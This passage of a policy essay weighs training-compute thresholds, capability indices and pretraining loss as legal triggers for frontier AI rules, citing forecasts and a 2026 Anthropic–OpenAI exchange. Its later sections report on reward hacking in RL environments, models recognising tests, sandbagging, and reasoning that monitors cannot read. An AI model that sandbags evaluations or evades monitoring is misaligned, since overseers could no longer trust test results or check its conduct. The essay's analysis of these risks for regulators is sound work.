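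Reinforcement learning is the biggest of these. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. They argued that scaling laws describe pretraining, and that developers refine the same base model so often that they would have to keep updating the count. They also considered later training too small to matter, since it usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14% in the cases they knew.

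That last reason did not hold for long. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training, and Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used to teach models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model stays below 10^26 under Heim and Koessler's rule but exceeds it under a rule that counts both. Heim's later study with Erben counts both, because it includes all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. The Commission does the same when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

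Reinforcement learning also requires the model to make attempts before the software can reward them, and the attempts can take much more computation than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the practice games too, because they were tailored to the program as it was at that point in training.

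They would, however, leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written, because other developers could reuse it like any other dataset. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. The European Commission follows the preamble and also counts the compute used to generate material that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute, about a quarter of the pretraining budget in the case of Microsoft's phi-4.

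But the Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could apparently lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data. Few companies would give away valuable training data just for this, but one slightly over the threshold might consider it.

There is more agreement about failed runs. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, does not count discarded versions of a model, since nothing from them ends up in the final one. The Commission similarly leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. The rule is practical, but it favours companies with large research budgets. A company might use ten times the compute of its final run to find a more efficient training method, and none of that would count. The Commission also excludes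 safety tests, which is sensible because a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

The hardest disputes are over whether to count the compute used to train a model that someone builds on. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models this way, from a larger one called Behemoth. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the teacher, and neither do Erben and colleagues. Epoch AI objects that much of the student's ability comes from the teacher. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But a rule that added the teacher's compute to every student would cover many small, cheap models, including some that can do little harm. Distillation is still the clearest exception to Heim and Koessler's claim that a developer can't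 cut compute without losing capability.

The rules also give different totals when a developer reuses a model's weights directly. A company might train four separate models with 4 × 10^24 operations each, join them as the experts in one larger model, and train the combination with another 2 × 10^24. The Commission adds up the compute behind all the weights, which gives 1.8 × 10^25, well above the European threshold. The Frontier Model Forum would also count all of it, because the company trained the parts together after joining them. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the original models plus the new training, which gives 6 × 10^24 and puts the same model below the threshold.

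Erben and colleagues argue that joining models mostly pools abilities the parts already had, so adding up their training compute overstates how capable the result is. That seems plausible for four similar models, but less so if each had learned something the others lacked. They also admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They saw no sign that this was becoming common, and suggest that regulators consider again whether to count all the compute if developers begin to exploit the rule.

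## Does training compute still pick out the models that matter?

A compute threshold can fail by covering too many models or by missing ones that matter. If it covers hundreds, officials will spend much of their time on models that are no longer remarkable. Officials may never hear about a leading model if a company can build it with less compute than the threshold. Forecasters in 2025 mostly warned about covering too many models, but figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest that missing important ones is the more urgent problem.

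### Covering too many models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold up to the end of 2028. They started from the total computing power used for AI worldwide, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data and another analyst's estimate of 3.4-fold, with three times as much weight on the latter. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

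Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90% of the total. The number of models also depends on the largest model's share. If the largest uses half of a year's training compute, at most two models of that size can be trained that year, but if it uses 5%, up to 20 can. They let this share vary across roughly that range and ran the forecast 1,000 times.

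Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projected the largest training run from spending on chips, the chips' speed and price, and the length of the run, then estimated how many other models would come near it.

| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
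|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | over 200 (60–500) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's come from scenarios in which investment in AI stalls or booms. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so an error in its compute estimates would affect both.

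Kumar and Manning's statistical model did well in early checks. It estimated that 23 AI models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. The true counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell inside its 90% intervals, but that was an easy test because they had built it on data from those years. By April 2025, Epoch AI's count had reached about 30, and an estimated two models had passed 10^26.

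The forecasts for the end of 2026 are harder to check. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so counts of models rely on estimates, and Anthropic now says that the public estimates for its own models were typically too high. If the estimates for other companies' models are also too high, such counts would overstate how many models have crossed 10^26.

Neither forecast directly measures a regulator's workload. Both include models that nobody offers in Europe or California. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made the second by training the first further, but a law might count them separately. The database also covers only notable models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, and fewer than half were notable. This omission matters little at 10^26 operations while training runs of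 that size are close to the frontier. But Epoch AI expects a run of that size to be average among notable models by 2030, so the true number of models above 10^26 could be well above 200.

A competent regulator could probably keep up with a few dozen models. With a few hundred, it would have to give most of them a light check or raise the threshold.

### Missing models that matter

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, had said on X that many used far less.

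Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But another company could match those Claude models without crossing the threshold, and it would have no duties under the law.

Anthropic's low figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, which now uses a lot of compute. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish had confirmed on X that the figure includes training after pretraining. It is unclear from this report whether the figure also includes the compute used to write synthetic data or to train a teacher model for distillation.

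Because the statement says only "most", Anthropic's strongest models may also have used more than 10^26 operations. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of AI training runs, said the statement was consistent with Mythos and Fable exceeding 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models began with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks several of them were below 10^26. If he is right, even a careful outsider's estimate was at least three times too high for those models. The statement covers only models that Anthropic released in 2026, so it doesn't reveal what the company is training now or how much compute its rivals use.

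### How a fixed threshold decays

The amount of compute needed for a given level of ability falls as developers find better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many standard tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same ones. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate:

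compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and would drop below the European threshold of 10^25 after a little over 15 months. After two years it would take 2.8 × 10^24.

The true rate is uncertain. In May 2025 Epoch AI cited estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, and at the lowest of these the tenfold drop would take almost four years. Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. Matching what a developer could achieve with that much compute then would now take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations at the slowest rate and 4 × 10^23 at the sixfold rate.

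The lower figure is especially open to doubt. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A rate of improvement measured among large models may therefore overstate how quickly someone with few chips could match those models' abilities.

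Test results reflect better algorithms. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that models trained with more compute were more accurate, but also that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 did better than older ones trained with the same amount.

Reinforcement learning has probably further changed how training compute relates to ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model abilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. The timing alone doesn't prove the cause, but Kaplan also credits large-scale reinforcement learning with clear gains in practical ability, 自由時報 reports. If an operation used for reinforcement learning improves a model's coding more than one used for pretraining, two models trained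 with the same total compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

Distillation can carry abilities from a model above the threshold to one below it. Nesov guesses that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the larger Mythos 5.

Training totals also leave out the compute that a company spends on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

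speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the compute for experiments while labour stays the same would speed up progress by about 37%, and doubling both compute and labour would double the rate of progress. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same time, and concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute. If Tadepalli is right, compute matters as much as ever, but a threshold based only on training runs leaves out an important part of it, the compute used for research.

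### Compute spent after training

Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, doesn't count towards a training threshold either. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14. If a user lets the model reason for a million tokens, or has it attempt the problem 1,000 times and keeps the best answer, the total rises to about 2 × 10^17. The result can be much better even though the model's weights and training compute are the same, especially when it is easy to check whether an attempt worked, such as when the model is trying to break into a computer.

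How dangerous a model is therefore depends partly on how much computation its users can afford, which nobody knows when training begins. A developer can also train a smaller model and make up some of the difference in capability by running it longer. And training may take a shrinking share of the world's AI compute. In one analysis that Kumar and Manning used, that share falls from 40% in 2026 to 20% by the end of 2027, a forecast they considered aggressive.

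*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that governments built their rules for frontier AI on the assumption that developers advance by scaling up pretraining, which few can afford and officials can monitor. If more progress comes from reasoning at the time of use, more developers may be able to compete in ways the rules don't cover. The essay recommends more transparency and a search for other technical bottlenecks that regulators could monitor.

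Someone has to pay for inference every time a model runs. A criminal group that gets hold of a capable model still needs a lot of chips to run thousands of copies, and a cloud company might notice that much use. Training compute is a poor guide to what such a group could do, though it still provides some information about the model the group starts with.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker made a broad case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), when few models had reached any of them. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often overtake much larger ones. For example, Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, soon fell behind Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Better data, access to tools, or more time to reason can improve a model without more training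 compute.

Hooker also argued that scaling laws reliably forecast how well a model will predict text, but not which abilities will appear at which size, so she saw no scientific basis for setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She added that a threshold hardly any existing model reached would do nothing about the harm models were already causing.

The two models in the Falcon example differ less in compute than in size. Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion, so by the usual formula, training took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. The Llama model, which was also newer, performed better with less than a twentieth of the parameters but about a fifth of the compute. Comparisons like this are strong evidence against a compute threshold that stays fixed for years, but weaker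 evidence against using compute to compare models of the same generation. Hooker suggested that governments that keep compute thresholds should let them move as models change, and should combine compute with other measures of risk.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Kumar and Manning, like Heim and Koessler, see compute as a first filter, which doesn't have to be exact if tests follow. But this defence works only against the complaint that a threshold covers too many models. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the mistake.

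Compute may still identify the very strongest models. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Those numbers are guesses, and even if they are right, another year of progress could let developers match Fable 5.0 with compute well below the threshold.

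Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California to keep reviewing its definitions and calls for ones that are simple, that let developers know early whether they are covered, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against training compute on the third, because it showed that outsiders had been overestimating the company's compute.

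Removing the threshold altogether could also burden small developers. The baseline standards that the Governor of California proposed in November would apply to all AI companies. If the state took "all" literally, a start-up training a small model for one task could face safety tests designed for a company like OpenAI. A threshold, even a crude one, spares most small developers that expense. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for this reason, but warns that the law's value depends on the state keeping its definition of "frontier" up to date.

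### Would a lower threshold work better?

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed cutting the training-compute threshold for large developers' models to a tenth of its current level, according to 自由時報. A California threshold of 10^25 would probably cover many of the Claude models that the state now misses, but it might not cover all of them, since McCandlish said that many were far below 10^26.

A lower threshold would also cover many more models. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a tenfold cut would raise the number covered from 24 to 77 at the end of 2026, and from 81 to 165 at the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. In October, the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches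 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill, which he attributes to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

A government could answer much of that objection by lowering the threshold only for companies above a certain size. SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lower threshold for those companies would cover more of their efficient models without adding any start-ups. But it would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model with little compute. The government would also have to keep lowering the threshold, by a factor of ten about every 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year. The next cut would be to 10^24, a level that 19 notable models had passed by the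 end of 2023.

The alternative is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, with the threshold fixed for three months at a time so that developers know what it is. They expect this rule to cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, though their 90% interval for 2026 is 6 to 29. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. An enormous run by one company could also suddenly release most of its competitors from scrutiny.

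This rule would keep the regulator's workload steady but miss more models that are dangerous without being new. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations and the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold in a year, as in Epoch AI's median forecast, the threshold rises to 2.3 × 10^26. If efficiency improves sixfold over the same year, a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 operations, just enough to meet the old threshold, now needs about 8 × 10^24, which is about 1/28 of the new threshold.

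Where to set a training-compute threshold depends on what officials are looking for. If they mainly want to see new abilities before anyone understands them, they should follow the largest training runs, and the threshold should rise as those runs grow. If they want to find every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because that ability remains dangerous even as models need less compute to reach it. A government could use a rising threshold for full examinations and a falling one for a short test of specific dangers. The falling threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, so the test would have to be cheap enough for a small developer to run.

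## Could a test of capability draw the line instead?

Legislators use training compute as an indicator of what a model can do, but Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed how weak an indicator it has become. A law could instead cover any model that scores high enough on a test of its abilities. Someone would have to decide what to test and what score is high enough, and then find a way to make developers run the test.

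### Absolute, relative and index tests

An absolute test checks whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. Developers write such tests into their safety frameworks. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can "help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). An evaluator can have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without a model, then measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it. Lawmakers still have to decide whether a gain of 15 percentage points is too much, and what counts as a basic technical background.

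The EU AI Act uses a relative test, which compares a model with the best ones. It reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, mainly those with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these, in substance, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to qualify. Its developer can rebut that presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

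The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The Commission must also consider how many people use the model, with a presumption of high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Annex doesn't set a pass mark for the benchmarks or say how to weigh them against the other criteria. That lets the Commission respond to a surprising model, but makes it hard for a developer to predict the decision.

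*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler relative test, which defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system that performs "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". It recommends basic outside auditing for all of these, and deeper auditing, with less reliance on the company's word, for the companies closest to the state of the art. Like a compute threshold tied to the largest training run, a relative test keeps the number of covered models manageable but stops covering older models that are still dangerous.

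An index test uses a single score for general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method also used to mark school exams. In its usual form, the method gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A single scale can measure both a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty. A model should get about half the marks on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, and a separate parameter describes how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the scale can keep measuring stronger models. But two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in biology or hacking, and no point on the scale marks where a model becomes dangerous.

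Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, can also serve as an index of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using it to compare models across companies. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities as we enter the ~0.68-0.7 log-perplexity window".

### The argument over pretraining loss

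To calculate the loss, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

Log-perplexity is therefore another name for loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its figure of 0.904 for GPT-4o corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

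Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a low loss may be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. These limits are stricter than a legal threshold because developers would have to stop at them, but a regulator could use the same measurements to decide which developers to watch.

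OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange. If the recent pace holds, OpenAI will enter Pachocki's window about two and a half months after that model.

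Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The figures below come from 机器之心's account, and the capability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Companies measure loss differently, so the losses are comparable only within a company.

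| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models gained more than 10 points with almost no change in loss, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

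Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse at very little cost to its business. Customers don't pay for a low loss, and several ordinary training choices raise it without weakening the finished model. To get a lower score on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to notice. This matters as much for a legal threshold as for a limit, because a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to score poorly on benchmarks, even though companies usually want to do well on them.

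Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the measure. They would have auditors read the training code and data, but think it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance when a company adopts a new training objective for other reasons. They still favour a limit on loss, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think it would slow development and companies could improve the standard over time.

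Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores rather than do what its developer wanted. As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the smallest base model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the largest.

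That evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason. Lower loss may also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out the reasoning that many monitoring systems read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

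He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. This combination describes what officials need to know better than any one number, but it is much harder to turn into a rule that lets a company know in advance whether the law applies to it.

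Comparing companies would at least be possible. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good predictors read the same passage and each has a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts.

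The first objection is the most serious for a regulator. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan wrote that a model's loss usually provides "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but a regulator can't assume that a model with a high loss needs no examination.

### The test comes too late

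Any capability test can bring a developer under the law only after someone has found out what its model can do, a problem that a compute threshold mostly avoids. If a law covers any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, and a start-up has just trained one, discovering that ability takes skilled testers and access to the model, perhaps with its safeguards removed. But the start-up has no duty to test the model or hand it over, because those duties fall on covered developers, and nobody has shown that it is one. If it never tests the model, it can truthfully say that it doesn't know of any dangerous ability.

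Relative tests make this worse, because a company also has to know how good its competitors' models are, and some of the best are unreleased. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's internal index, while a model it was using internally in November scored 186.3. Rivals could compare their models only with the first score until Anthropic chose to publish the second in December. A law would have to specify whether unreleased models count towards the frontier, and somebody would have to collect their scores.

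One option, which Heim and Koessler favour, is to use a compute threshold as a first filter and then test the models above it. Spending could also serve as the filter. But a dangerous model that the filter misses would never be tested. If the filter catches 80% of dangerous models and the tests identify 90% of those, the law covers 72% of dangerous models. Better tests could raise that to 80% at most.

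The filter therefore has to be low, which is practical if the first round of testing is cheap. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. Running a standard set of automated benchmarks on that many models is quite feasible, but running a full trial with human novices for each would not be. Adding a spending filter might catch a big company's most efficient models, but not a small company's.

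Using a capability test to decide which developers a law covers is circular if only covered developers have to take the test. This problem is easier to solve if the law has a lower tier that requires little more than providing information or taking a short test. The EU already has part of this structure. Developers of general-purpose models below the 10^25 threshold have lighter duties, including keeping technical documentation that the AI Office can request, so the Commission has a legal relationship with many developers before it decides whether their models pose systemic risk.

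A law could also make every developer assess its own models and punish false answers, as tax authorities do with income. This needs no filter, but the penalties have to cover failing to test as well as lying, or developers could avoid them by not testing. The penalties also have to be large. With a maximum fine of $1 million, as in SB 53, and a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a developer that breaks the law would pay at most $100,000 on average. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about 70 times as much. Outsiders can check a developer's answers about a released model by running the benchmarks themselves, but they can't do this for a model that never leaves the company.

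To make self-assessment fair to small developers, the government would have to publish the test and say how thoroughly to run it. A university group can run a published test on a few chips, but without that guidance it can't be expected to work out whether its model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon.

Another option is to require tests at fixed points in training, such as each time a run's compute doubles, and again before anyone at the company uses the model for real work. Officials could then learn about a dangerous ability months before release. But a developer has to know the schedule applies to it, so some other threshold must trigger the testing. Tests during pretraining are also limited, since a base model has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools well. Loss is easy to measure at that stage, but GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss and ended up 15.5 points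 apart on Anthropic's index. Testing would have to continue through reinforcement learning, and probably after release, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

Of these options, only self-assessment removes the need for an earlier trigger based on something other than capability, and it depends on the honesty and competence of companies the regulator may never have heard of. It seems most workable to find developers with a low filter that doesn't rely on capability, then use short capability tests to decide how closely to watch them.

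### How reliable are the results?

Even a developer that wants to test properly can get the wrong answer. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for models with ordinary prompts and tools and for models with prompts and tools that testers have worked to improve, even though the underlying model can be the same. Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI has a similar weakness, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in the publicly available one. This difference in setup may explain some of the gap between Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4.

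Statistical error is smaller but matters near a threshold. On the public index, Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8). If a law set its threshold at 160, nobody could say with confidence that either model was above it. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154.0, about 8.5 points below Fable 5, which came out less than seven months later. At that pace, an error of three points equals two or three months of progress. An error of that size is acceptable in a rule that covers models up to a year behind the best, since few models would be close enough to the line to be affected.

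The law would also have to specify which version of the index it uses. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's version and 169.9 on Anthropic's. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group, Anthropic's version adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and too few results link the two sets for the scores to be directly comparable. A company that can choose its own benchmarks can also influence its score.

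Test results can also be wrong because the model recognises the test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites findings by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic that frontier models can tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of ability (sandbagging) or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.95 at distinguishing tests from real use when the work involved acting over several steps, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Newer models are probably better at it. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat, but a reassuring result becomes harder to trust. O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving independent evaluators standard access, and strengthening safeguards after release so that less depends on the test.

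Once a test's questions have spread across the internet, developers can also train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Tests also become less useful as models improve. When researchers published MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A legal threshold of 85% on MMLU would have looked demanding in 2020 but would have covered almost every serious model a few years later.

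High scores on capability tests are much stronger evidence than low ones. If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it can clearly do the task. If it fails, the testers may have used poor tools or stopped too early, or the model may have held back. This is a problem for the EU's rebuttal procedure, in which a developer above the compute threshold escapes the heavier duties by showing that its model is weak. The Commission would be relying on low scores from the developer that benefits from them. It could reduce the problem by having its own experts try to improve on those scores before it accepts them.

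### A definition that an agency keeps up to date

Maldonado wants Congress to leave the details to an agency because any test will go out of date. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult industry and define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. It would follow a set process for updating the definition. Maldonado worries about the familiar problems with a fixed compute threshold, and also that legal definitions in different places may diverge.

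She sees a partial model in Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission change the Act's thresholds without new legislation and lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. An agency that regularly tests models would notice sooner than a legislature would that a benchmark was no longer useful.

Maldonado wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and the category to stay small, but these aims are hard to combine. An absolute test will cover more models every year as methods improve, while a relative test drops older models that still have the dangerous capabilities. The agency would have to choose one test or use both, and Congress would do better to make such an important decision itself than to leave it to technical staff.

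The proposal also doesn't say how the center would find out about models whose developers haven't agreed to let it test them. Its current agreements are voluntary. Along with the definition, Congress would need to require developers to notify the center or take a screening test, and that requirement would have to be triggered by something a developer knows before training ends.

Companies would need notice too. If the center tightened the definition in the middle of a six-month training project, a developer could become covered without having planned for the tests or the security. Publishing each change several months ahead would help, but in 2026 several months was long enough for Anthropic to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The center would also have more power over companies than it has ever had, and its reported ties to the White House would give both the companies and their critics reason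 to ask who was really setting the definition.

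## Should the trigger be the model, its use or the company?

Training compute, benchmark scores and pretraining loss are all measurements of a model. A law can also apply because of how someone uses AI, such as to decide who gets a loan, or because of which company develops it.

The trigger determines who the law covers, not what it requires of them. For example, a model's training compute triggers SB 53, but many of the law's duties concern how the company behaves.

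### Models and uses

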